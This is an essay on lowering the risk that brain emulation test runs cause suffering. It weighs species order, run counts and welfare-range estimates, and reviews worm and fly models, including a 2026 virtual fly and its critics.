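# Lowering the risk of suffering in brain emulation research: the order of work, the design of test runs, and review

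## What brain emulation involves and how test runs could cause suffering

Brain emulation is the attempt to copy a particular nervous system into software closely enough that the copy works for the same reasons as the original. Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom laid out a technical roadmap for it in 2008. Neuroscientists want a brain they can inspect and alter at will, clinicians want to test treatments on an emulation, and some AI researchers hope that a machine modeled on the human brain would be easier to align with human values. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and the most complete models so far are of worms and flies.

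An accurate copy of an animal's brain might be able to suffer as the animal does. A faulty copy might suffer too, perhaps in ways the animal never would, and a team will probably run many faulty copies before it gets an accurate one. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately left ethics and consciousness out of their technical survey, so most of the thinking about this problem comes from a few philosophers.

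The survey distinguishes brain emulation from brain simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the real brain when it gets the same inputs, by any means. An emulation must also produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model would pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, because a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would recall the memory or report that there was none.

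Emulations can differ greatly depending on the "chosen level of detail". One team might treat each neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold, while another models the channels that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish whether a model counts as an emulation from how accurate it is. A model can have the right kind of parts, connected in the right way, and still predict the original's activity badly. This matters for welfare because such a model could contain the machinery for pain and run it wrongly.

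### Recording, mapping and modelling

Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal, using either electrodes or fluorescent markers that light up under a microscope when a cell is active. They may also switch chosen neurons on or off with light to see how this affects the rest of the network.

Technicians map the brain after the animal dies. They fix it chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Any suffering up to this point is the animal's, and laboratories already have rules about animal suffering. The connectome is only a description, and storing it doesn't simulate any brain activity.

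In the modelling step, researchers write equations for the neurons and synapses, and a computer calculates what each of them does from moment to moment. Researchers adjust the model's parameters until it reproduces the firing rates and spike timing they recorded, which they can check only by running it. The first run that could involve any experience is therefore an early fitting run, of a model that nobody expects to work yet. Later runs check the model against recordings the team held back. Others connect it to a simulated or robotic body, so that sensory input drives it and the team can compare its behaviour with the animal's.

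### Why one emulation takes many runs

A wiring diagram doesn't specify most of the parameters an emulation needs. It shows that two neurons connect, but current connectomes mostly lack the molecular information that would show how strong the connection is or what effect it has. Recordings of neural activity help only somewhat. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving every spike, datasets that combine structure and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare, and passive recordings often fit more than one set of parameters.

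No one knows which biological details matter, either. The candidates include gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and neuromodulators (slow chemical signals). Zanichelli and colleagues regard this as an empirical question, which teams will answer by building models, seeing where they fail and collecting better data. The number of versions grows quickly. Six disputed features, each included or left out, give 64 models to compare before anyone tunes a parameter. Most of these versions will fail, and the team will delete or alter them after learning from them. If a failed model could feel, it would have spent its whole existence malfunctioning.

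Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds a human brain emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers. Many of her starting settings are averages across those brains, and at first her processing has little coherence. The company adjusts her by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, she reaches a condition like dreaming or psychosis, in which she plausibly has sensations, emotions and conscious thoughts in a disjointed stream. Consistent thinking takes about another million years. Bradley and Saad don't offer this as a forecast of the typical case. The millions of years are invented, and a real team could start from one brain instead of an average of thousands. But it seems realistic that all that processing would come before Emma could tell anyone how it felt.

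Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, made a related argument in 2003, which io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes. He thought that the first machines to meet the minimum conditions for consciousness would have all kinds of functional deficits and would experience them. He argued that no ethics committee would approve engineering human infants with cognitive impairments for research, and that the first conscious machines could be in the same position as those infants, with nobody on the committee to represent them. Metzinger later called for a global moratorium on research that risks creating artificial consciousness.

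Some faults in an emulation would probably just leave it unconscious rather than unhappy, and others might not affect its mood, but a team may be unable to tell which kind of fault it has. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reviews several arguments of this sort and describes how two kinds of ignorance combine. Engineering errors could cause suffering, and researchers who cannot tell when a system has become conscious would not know there was anything to stop. *Does whole brain emulation entail…* points out that an emulation can have a mental disorder because its builders introduced a flaw or because the original brain had the disorder, so getting the engineering right would not remove the risk entirely.

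### Whether software could feel at all

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed how to treat emulations while nobody knows whether they can suffer. His principle of analogy, a rule of assuming the most, is to treat an emulation as having the mental properties of the original until evidence shows otherwise. By this rule, if pinching a rat's tail is cruel, so is pinching the emulated rat's tail. Someone can follow the rule while doubting that the emulated rat feels anything. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that he expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and "no easy way to prove it". He also suggested that useful evidence might have to wait until people could question a human emulation, by which time most of the animal runs would be over.

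In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg gave two examples of evidence that an emulation is not conscious. If the electrical activity inside it looked nothing like the animal's, that would suggest the copy was not close. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest a lack of consciousness, though he added that this was getting closer to something worrisome. His hesitation seems right, and it exposes a weakness in the rule, because comparison with a healthy animal gives little guidance about bad copies. A half-working emulation will usually show abnormal activity, so a team could cite the abnormality as grounds for dropping its precautions in the very cases that worried Metzinger.

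The rule is based on functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how the parts of a system affect one another and not on what the parts are made of. Chomanski quotes an argument from neuroscience by Tyler Bancroft that leads towards the same conclusion. Bancroft argues that consciousness is a product of the brain and that brain cells obey the laws of physics. Mathematics can therefore describe what the cells do as precisely as anyone likes, and a computer can solve the equations. So a computer can reproduce the activity of a brain, and we have to consider that it might reproduce the consciousness as well.

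The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, whose objections Chomanski summarises, suggests that consciousness might depend on the brain's specific hardware, for instance on the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. An emulation would then have to copy the brain in much finer detail, perhaps below the level of the neuron, to have a chance of being conscious. On this view, early, coarse models probably could not suffer, but later, more detailed ones may be able to.

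A broader objection is that adding detail does not make an emulation more likely to be conscious. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with its target, from a duplicate, which has the same relevant physical properties and obeys the same causal processes. By that standard, an emulation on an ordinary computer is only a detailed simulation, because switching transistors is a different physical process from moving ions across a membrane. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a duplicate will expect such an emulation to feel nothing, however accurate it is. They would have to reconsider for neuromorphic computers, whose circuits physically imitate neurons.

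### Why uncertainty is enough, and how to count

A research team doesn't need to settle this dispute before deciding how to run a test. Suppose it could learn the same thing from two plans, one involving ten hours of running emulation and the other a hundred. If there is any real chance that the emulation suffers, the shorter plan is better. A researcher who puts that chance at 1% and a colleague who puts it at 90% will both prefer the shorter plan, and will disagree only about how much money or delay it is worth. Only someone practically certain that the emulation cannot suffer could be indifferent between the plans on welfare grounds, and it's hard to see what could justify that much confidence while philosophers remain divided over functionalism.

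Bradley and Saad use a similar threshold. They hold that a system merits moral consideration if, on our evidence, there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own. One worry is that a tiny probability, multiplied by enough runs, could make it wrong to run almost any neural network on a laptop. Excluding negligible probabilities deals with the least plausible cases, but which probabilities count as negligible is a matter of judgement.

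The considerations so far fit into one product:

*expected harm = number of runs × subjective time per run × probability of sentience × severity if sentient*

Subjective time is the time that passes inside the emulation, which can differ greatly from laboratory time. Bradley and Saad mention a 2021 supercomputer model of a human-scale cerebellum that ran 600 times more slowly than the activity it modelled, so an hour of computing covered six seconds of that activity. Exposure is the number of runs multiplied by the subjective time of each. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Severity is how bad an average hour would be, which could be zero if the emulation's experiences were neutral or pleasant.

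Different precautions act on different terms. Starting with a simpler species, or with an isolated circuit instead of a whole brain, should lower the probability of sentience and perhaps the severity of any suffering. Shorter runs reduce subjective time. Keeping the emulation asleep or sedated might make any experience milder or prevent it. Independent review mainly reduces the number of runs, because a reviewer can reject a batch that would repeat what the team already knows. Tests for consciousness don't directly lower any of the terms, but they might provide some evidence about the probability of sentience, which would otherwise be a guess.

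A team can calculate its exposure from its logs, but the last two terms, the probability that an emulation is sentient and the severity of its experiences, are guesses because nobody can measure them. Suppose a team does a thousand runs of one subjective hour each, with a 5% probability of sentience and a severity of 0.2 on a scale where 1 is an hour of moderate pain in the original animal. The expected harm is then equal to ten hours of moderate pain. It falls to six minutes if both guesses are ten times lower and rises to a thousand hours if both are ten times higher. No one can rule out any of these estimates as unreasonable. But halving the number of runs halves the expected harm under all of them, so exposure deserves attention even from people who will never agree about consciousness.

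The formula also leaves out some possible harms. According to *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), philosophers generally take the capacity for states such as pain to be enough for moral status. It is less clear whether that capacity is necessary. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, lists arguments for and against the idea that a system could fare well or badly without experiencing anything, though several respondents flatly rejected it. Bradley and Saad worry about deception and wrongful destruction as well as suffering, and the formula counts neither. It also counts two identical runs as twice the harm of one, which would be disputed by a philosopher who thinks that identical runs amount to a single experience.

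A more practical difficulty is that lowering one term can raise another. A team that emulates several small animals before it tries a mouse will carry out thousands of runs it could otherwise have skipped. The team may also learn so little from very short runs that it has to repeat them. A precaution lowers the expected harm only if it doesn't raise another term by as much.

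## Choosing the order of species

The usual proposal for emulating a human brain is to start with the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, then move on to the fruit fly, the larval zebrafish, the mouse and other mammals before attempting a human. If simpler animals are less likely to suffer, a team that follows this order will make most of its mistakes where they do the least harm.

Researchers who recommend something like this order have mostly done so for technical reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues want teams to collect structural, functional and molecular data from the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, work out which biological details matter, and apply what they learn to mammals, whose brains nobody can yet record in full. Collins (2019) proposed insects as an intermediate goal in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* because a human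 brain was out of reach, and because a working virtual insect might persuade funders that the larger project was not too ambitious. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Whole brain emulation*, considers it very likely that simple organisms will be emulated before humans, which would give society some warning.

So researchers will probably follow this broad order whether or not they care about welfare. A team that does care can still choose how many of its runs to do on the lower steps, whether to skip a step, and where to place fish in the order.

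| Species | Neurons | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Weak: it learns to avoid harm but seems to lack a brain region that combines the senses |
| Fruit fly (adult) | 140,000 | Substantial but disputed: flies meet six of eight criteria for pain |
| Zebrafish (larva) | about 100,000 | Substantial but disputed: painkillers change its response to irritants |
| Mouse | 70 million | Strong |
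| Rhesus macaque | about 6 billion | Strong |
| Human | 86 billion | People can report their experiences |

The worm's neuron count comes from Zanichelli and colleagues. The fly, mouse and human counts come from *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons, one of the survey's co-authors. A fly has nearly 500 times as many neurons as a worm, a mouse has 500 times as many as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. A fly larva has around 3,000 neurons and a fully mapped connectome, so it could serve as a step between the worm and the fly.

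### Worms, flies and fish

Worms show some of the behavior that makes people suspect sentience. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how worms learn to avoid chemicals and temperatures that they associate with harm. In 2023 Ling Fei Tee, Kotaro Kimura and colleagues reported that worms sped up two- to threefold when they received an electric shock, and kept up that speed for more than a minute after the current stopped. They suggested that the response might reflect something like fear. However, the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argued in 2022 that the worm lacks a brain region that integrates information from different senses, which many researchers treat as important evidence for pain. This absence is stronger evidence in worms than it would be in most animals, because scientists have the worm's entire wiring diagram and are less likely to have missed such a region.

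For flies, the most thorough assessment is by Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, who reviewed more than 350 studies. They used eight criteria that Jonathan Birch and others had developed for animals such as octopuses and crabs. Three are anatomical: the animal has nociceptors (sensory cells that respond to damage), it has brain regions that integrate the senses, and pathways connect the two. The other five concern drugs and behaviour:

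- Painkillers or the body's own equivalents change how the animal responds to injury.
- It weighs avoiding harm against other goals, such as food.
- It protects or tends a wound.
- It learns to avoid harm in ways that go beyond becoming more or less sensitive.
- It seeks out painkillers when injured.

Under Birch's framework, the evidence is strong when researchers are highly confident that a group of animals meets at least five criteria. Gibbons and colleagues found that adult flies and mosquitoes meet six. The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* points out that this score is higher than those of some animals that British law already recognises as sentient.

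The score counts the indicators that have good evidence behind them, so six out of eight doesn't mean a 75% chance of sentience. A missing point usually means that too few people have done the experiment. Gibbons and colleagues found no insect that clearly failed a criterion, but they found large gaps in the research on juveniles. The lower score of fly larvae is therefore a poor reason to choose them over adults, though their smaller nervous systems might be a reasonable one.

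Individual results can be interpreted in different ways. *Insects feel chronic pain after injury* (2019), a news release, reports work by Greg Neely's group at the University of Sydney. The group damaged a nerve in one leg of a fly, let the injury heal, and found that the other legs had become hypersensitive. Neely's group calls this chronic pain, but the experiment measured a lasting change in how readily the fly tries to escape, which could happen without the fly feeling anything.

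Adamo (2019) thinks insects in general probably don't feel pain. Adamo argues that there is little evidence that insect brains have a coordinated network like the one thought to matter for human pain. Even a modest capacity for pain would take some neurons, and it's unclear that insects would benefit enough to make up for this, since fairly simple artificial circuits can produce adaptive behaviour without experience. Asterisk's *The case for insect consciousness* draws the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. Pain discourages an animal from repeating a mistake and helps it choose between competing goals, so feelings should be useful to any mobile animal that faces complicated trade-offs. Both arguments depend on what resources feelings require and how useful they are, and nobody has measured either. The Asterisk argument might also apply to worms, which move around and make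 trade-offs too.

Research on fish pain has a longer history. In 2003 Lynne Sneddon and colleagues injected bee venom or acetic acid into the lips of trout. The fish rocked from side to side and took much longer than other trout to start eating again, and those given acid rubbed their lips on the gravel. Morphine reduced these behaviours. In 2017 Javier Lopez-Luna, Sneddon and colleagues tested zebrafish larvae five days after fertilisation, which is about the age that matters for emulation. Weak acetic acid in the water made the larvae less active, and aspirin, lidocaine or morphine prevented the change. The neuroscientist Brian Key has argued that fish don't feel pain because they lack the layered cortex that he thinks pain requires. Cynthia Schuck-Paim and colleagues (2025) estimated that a trout left to suffocate in air has about ten minutes of moderate to intense pain. This is useful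 as an estimate of severity, but it assumes that trout are sentient.

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, a 2024 statement signed by hundreds of scientists and philosophers, reports strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds. It reports "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. This places the fly and the zebrafish in the same category, with weaker support for consciousness than the mouse.

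### Fly or fish first

A larval zebrafish has fewer neurons than an adult fly but is a vertebrate. A team that orders species by number of neurons would therefore emulate the fish first, while a team that thinks vertebrates are more likely to be sentient would start with the fly.

Size is a poor guide here. The difference between 100,000 and 140,000 neurons is trivial next to the other steps, and ranking species by neuron count gives odd results elsewhere too. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 257 billion neurons for the elephant, three times the human figure, but that is no reason to emulate a human before an elephant.

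UK law favours emulating flies first. According to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, anyone in the United Kingdom who experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs a licence. This covers zebrafish larvae once they can feed themselves, but not flies of any age. A team might apply Sandberg's principle of analogy by giving each emulation the protection that laboratory rules give the original animal. It would then protect its emulated fish but not its emulated flies, even though flies scored six points out of eight. These rules don't show how likely either animal is to suffer.

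The data favor the larval zebrafish in some ways and the fly in others. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have recorded from about 80% of the larval zebrafish's brain at once, a larger share than for any other animal. Better recordings leave fewer parameters to guess, which should mean fewer failed runs. But the fly's connectomes are finished, while researchers are still correcting the zebrafish's.

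The fish's biggest advantage is that its brain has the same main divisions as a mouse's, so what a team learns from it is more likely to carry over to the mouse. That similarity is also a reason to think the fish can suffer. Any species used as practice for the mouse tends to raise this problem, because the similarities that make it useful also make it more likely that it can suffer.

It seems best to start with the fly and to use the fish only for questions that the fly can't answer, such as those about structures that vertebrates share and insects lack. This recommendation depends on the fish being somewhat more likely than the fly to be sentient, which is a common view, but the pain studies don't establish it.

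### When starting low reduces harm

Suppose that a team going straight to mice would need *N* mouse runs. If it does *F* fly runs first, it learns enough to need *M* fewer mouse runs. Let *w* be the expected harm of one run, which is the probability that the emulation is sentient multiplied by the severity of the harm if it is. Suppose also that all runs last equally long in subjective time.

Going straight to mice has an expected harm of *N* × *w*(mouse). Starting with flies has an expected harm of *F* × *w*(fly) + (*N* − *M*) × *w*(mouse). The second total is lower only when

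*F × w(fly) < M × w(mouse)*

*N* has dropped out, so the team doesn't need to know how many mouse runs the whole project would take. If run lengths differ, the team can count subjective hours instead of runs.

If 20,000 fly runs make 5,000 mouse runs unnecessary, starting with flies reduces expected harm only if the weight given to a fly is less than a quarter (5,000 ÷ 20,000) of the weight given to a mouse.

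Doubts about whether software can feel anything mostly cancel out of this comparison. Someone who sees only a 5% chance of it should multiply both weights by 5%, which leaves their ratio unchanged. However, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, suggest that early emulations may need finer detail than later ones, because teams won't yet know what they can safely leave out. If a team models its flies more finely than its mice, anyone who thinks consciousness depends on fine detail should raise the fly's weight.

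Published estimates can give the letters rough values. In a 2017 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser gave fruit flies two probabilities of being conscious, 10% and 25%. If we use the higher one and treat the mouse as certainly conscious, the fly's weight is less than a quarter of the mouse's as long as a conscious fly suffers less intensely than a mouse. With the 10% figure, the fly could suffer more than twice as intensely as the mouse and the plan would still reduce expected harm.

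In 2023, Bob Fischer and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities also published estimates of severity. They estimated each species' welfare range, the distance between an animal's best and worst possible states, on a scale where the human range is 1. They also adjusted for the probability that the species is sentient, so the results can stand in for *w* if a bad run takes up the same share of every animal's range. Their list doesn't include mice or fruit flies. The closest substitutes are the pig, with a median estimate of 0.515, and the black soldier fly, with 0.013.

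On these figures the fly's weight is a fortieth of the mammal's, far below the example's limit of a quarter. The 20,000 fly runs add 260 units of expected harm, and the 5,000 mouse runs they replace would have added 2,575. A mouse may well have a smaller range than a pig, but the plan still reduces expected harm if the mouse's figure is above 0.052, about a tenth of the pig's.

These estimates are extremely uncertain, however, and the range for the black soldier fly runs from 0 to 0.196. At the top of that range, the fly runs would add 3,920 units, and the team would do less expected harm by going straight to mice. Someone who takes insect suffering very seriously could therefore reject the fly stage to reduce expected harm, which is the same reason most people would accept it.

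The estimates also help in assessing zebrafish, because they include a relative, the carp, with a median of 0.089. If the pig again stands in for the mouse, 20,000 fly runs must make about 505 mouse runs unnecessary to be worthwhile, while 20,000 fish runs must make about 3,460 unnecessary, so a fish run would have to be roughly seven times as informative as a fly run. If the fly stage comes first, the fish stage should be credited only with the mouse runs it makes unnecessary beyond those the fly stage already has.

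The same test applies to the worm. With the worm's weight close to zero, the worm stage is worth doing even if it saves very few later runs, but not if it saves none.

### Cheap runs

One objection is that small emulations need so little computing that teams will run far too many of them. Schons estimates that consumer gaming hardware can run a model of the fly's whole brain, while the simplest kind of mouse model needs about 20 graphics processors (GPUs). If the computing needed rises in proportion to the number of neurons, 500 fly runs use as much as one mouse run. A team that moved its computing from mice to flies would then reduce harm only if a fly's moral weight were below a five-hundredth of a mouse's. Rethink Priorities' median estimates don't support a ratio that low.

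With those medians, saving 5,000 mouse runs justifies at most about 198,000 fly runs. An automated search could quickly exceed that limit, for example by comparing 64 versions of a model, each with 3,100 parameter settings. Teams can avoid this by setting a maximum number of fly runs in advance and estimating how many mouse runs they are likely to save, rather than ignoring the number of fly runs because each one counts for much less than a mouse run.

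Runs outside the project are harder to limit. Collins hopes that virtual insects will be useful for robotics and artificial intelligence as well as neuroscience. Once a good fly emulation is public, anyone with a gaming computer could run it for purposes that don't reduce the number of mouse runs. A team that releases its model should probably include some of that use in *F*, even though it can only guess the amount.

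Success with insects might also lead to more mouse runs. Collins and Zanichelli and colleagues both expect working emulations of small animals to help justify large investments in mammals. The fly stage could then make each mouse project less wasteful while increasing the number of mouse projects. But mouse research is already advancing independently. Schons thinks recent advances make it possible to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. If people will attempt mouse emulation anyway, it's better that they do so after learning from flies.

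### Whether the lessons carry over

The value of *M* depends on how much of what a team learns from a fly also applies to a mouse. Schons gives several reasons to doubt that recording techniques will transfer. A species may lack the genetic tools for making its neurons fluoresce, it may not tolerate being held still under a microscope, or its neurons may sit too deep for light to reach. Each organism often needs its own breakthroughs. Methods for slicing, imaging and tracing a brain transfer much better.

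Besides these problems with collecting data, a team has to know whether what it learns from fixing errors in one species' model will apply to the next species. This probably depends on the kind of error. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that only a few of the worm's neurons are thought to fire all-or-none spikes and that most of the rest rely on graded signals. A team could therefore perfect its model of the worm and learn little about how to fit the spiking neurons that dominate a mouse's brain.

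Other lessons seem to apply to more species. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head and tracked the responses across more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently than the wiring diagram predicted, because some pass between neurons outside the synapses. A mouse emulation built from the connectome alone could miss such signals too, and it's much better to discover this problem in a worm. Lessons about software bugs and mistakes in the fitting procedure should also carry over, since these have little to do with the species.

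Sandberg and Bostrom give a further reason for some optimism. They think emulating a brain mainly requires a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, rather than an understanding of how the whole brain works. Nobody knows how many of those local rules insects and mammals share, but if they share enough, differences in the overall layout of their brains will matter less.

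If only a tenth of the expected savings appear in this example, the 20,000 fly runs save 500 mouse runs instead of 5,000, and the fly's weight has to be below a fortieth of the mouse's. That is almost exactly the ratio between the black soldier fly and the pig, so the benefit disappears. But lessons from flies that carry over to mice may also save runs on macaques and humans, and the condition leaves out those savings. A team can include the human runs saved by multiplying their number by *w*(human) and adding the result to the right-hand side.

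The team would be unwise to finish all the fly runs before checking whether their lessons apply to mice. A small early trial on mouse tissue or a partial mouse model could show which lessons transfer, and the team could then drop fly runs whose results wouldn't.

### Consent as a reason for fewer animal steps

One argument for keeping the animal stage short before moving to human volunteers is that a volunteer can consent to a scan, and the resulting emulation might be able to ask the team to stop. A mouse can't agree to take part in research or tell anyone that it is in distress.

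The volunteer and the emulation are in different positions. In Bradley and Saad's scenario, the company emulates flies, mice and rhesus monkeys before it builds Emma. Her donors volunteered, but she is the one who might suffer, and in her early, incoherent state she can't give or withdraw consent or describe what is happening to her.

A donor's consent might still matter to some extent. If the emulation of a single donor turns out to have that person's memories and values, the donor's decision is like agreeing in advance to a dangerous operation. The comparison is much weaker for a damaged copy that shares few of those memories, and weaker still for Emma, who is an average of thousands of people, none of whom could consent on her behalf.

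Suppose a team needs 1,000 human runs and the emulation can talk sensibly about its condition only in the last 100. Its consent and reports can protect it only in those 100 runs. In the other 900, the subject is as unable to describe its condition as a mouse, and it probably has a greater capacity for suffering. On the Rethink Priorities scale, again using the pig's value for the mouse, 1,000 extra mouse runs would reduce expected harm if they made more than 515 of those 900 human runs unnecessary.

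Consent counts for more once emulations work well, because a coherent human emulation can say that something is wrong and the team can stop. A mouse emulation that works well may only flinch or freeze, if it has a simulated body at all. So a team might reasonably leave its mouse emulation imperfect and make the last refinements on the emulation of a consenting human, provided that it has already used animals to get past the incoherent stage. Some teams will want an accurate mouse anyway. Live Science reports that some people hope virtual animals could replace living ones in medical research, and a team with that aim has to weigh the extra mouse runs against the living mice they would spare.

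## Deciding when one species is done well enough to move on

A team that moves from flies to mice too early loses much of the benefit of the fly stage. But if it insists on a perfect fly emulation first, it will keep running fly emulations long after it has stopped learning anything useful about mice from them.

A team can get a rough stopping rule by comparing fly runs with mouse runs for the next batch instead of the whole stage. By Rethink Priorities' median estimates, another forty fly runs are worth doing if they will probably make at least one mouse run unnecessary. To estimate that, the team has to know what its fly model gets right and why, and the record so far suggests that this is easy to misjudge.

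### Forty years of worm models

John White and colleagues published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, after about 15 years of work. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it showed roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions. White's group assembled it from images of five worms, including a larva and a male, so it does not describe any single animal.

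OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began in 2011, tried to build a working simulated animal from the diagram. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) describe a modular simulation of the worm's neurons and soft body, to which researchers can add new data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it can produce basic crawling, but that following chemical trails, seeking a preferred temperature and learning are still goals. The modellers had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to borrow values from other species. Signals in the model also travelled only from the neurons to the body, so nothing the body did could affect the neurons.

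BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's group published in December 2024, adds the missing feedback by combining models of the worm's brain, body and surroundings (National Biomedical Imaging Center, *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*). The simulated worm responds to simple sensory input and moves in a realistic zigzag. This is progress, but a living worm also learns which smells go with food, searches systematically when food disappears, and sleeps.

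The signals that bypass the worm's synapses include neuropeptides, small molecules that can act on cells with no synaptic connection to the neuron that released them. *First wireless map of worm's nervous system revealed*, from the British research funder UKRI, notes that most of the worm's neurons seem to make both neuropeptides and receptors for them. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues cite evidence that some neuropeptides act within seconds, and that many fast connections between worm neurons depend on the packets that cells use to release neuropeptides. Modellers therefore may not be able to leave neuropeptides out of short runs on the assumption that they act slowly.

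Neuroscientists anticipated this kind of problem. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2013 commentary in which Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann asked what researchers would need to know beyond the synaptic connections. Much of that information is still missing for the worm. One of the larger recording projects recorded about 150 neurons in the heads of about 60 worms, at fewer than two images per second.

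### What the fly model gets right

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of the adult fly's brain, with more than 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a simple model from this data in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It treats each neuron as a point that sums its inputs and slowly leaks charge. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. Connection strengths are fixed, so the model cannot learn. The model has only one free parameter, the size of a single synapse's effect, and the team took the other values from earlier research.

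The team tested the model mainly on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 helps lift it. When the team made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it responded in only one run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

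The team then compared the model with living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 did. Of the 95 types that the model predicted would not move the proboscis, four did.

Shiu and colleagues report more than 90% accuracy, and their figures give 95%. However, 92 of the 106 types had no effect in real flies, so predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. The model found 10 of the 14 types that do move the proboscis, with one false alarm, which is more informative than the overall accuracy. This is still impressive for a model with one free parameter.

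The model did less well at predicting which neurons a fly needs to start feeding on sugar. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding when activated. The model correctly showed all ten responding to sugar and eight of them triggering MN9. Flies need five of the ten to start feeding, but the model clearly identified only three of those. Silencing a fourth in the model reduced MN9's firing by less than the team's 20% cutoff.

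The fly model's failures are useful too. It missed a cell type called Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitor. This may be because every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so activating an inhibitory neuron by itself can't change anything. The model also missed Usnea, a cell type that strongly affects feeding in real flies. The team suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, and blocking a gene it needs to process them had the same effect as silencing the cells. So at least some of the signalling that makes worms hard to model also matters in flies.

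### The virtual fly of March 2026

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly walking around a sandpit, cleaning itself and eating a piece of banana. Dots representing its neurons light up alongside. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, claimed in a post quoted by Futurism that the video showed "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

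The company soon published a technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The system repeats four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust settling on an antenna, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons in the model by Shiu and colleagues.
2. The brain model calculates how this activity spreads over the next 15 milliseconds.
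3. The software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "go forward", "turn" or "groom". A real fly has more than 1,000 of these neurons.
4. NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body, carries out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses next.

The brain model selects a behaviour, and the body software performs it. Other researchers built the walking controllers and trained them to imitate real flies, and Eon Systems modified them slightly. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly a stimulus drives the sensory neurons and how sharply a command neuron turns the body. The system also includes a model of the fly's visual system, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does.

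The team also acknowledges in the post that hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing from the model, and that the results don't prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

Critics objected mainly to the claim of an upload. The Carboncopies Foundation, which works towards human brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body with built-in walking and balance can make even random signals look like fly behaviour. The simple environment could hide errors too, since the fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation also points out that the neurons lighting up in the video belong to the separate visual model.

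*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests replacing the connectome with a short script: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same. Eon's system doesn't include the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, whose roughly 15,000 neurons turn the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements in a living fly.

Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington made this point in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a model of the worm's connectome to the body of a virtual fly. They used deep reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train an artificial network that translated between the two. The virtual fly walked, even though the connectome came from an animal without legs.

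The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, concedes that the company's system is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

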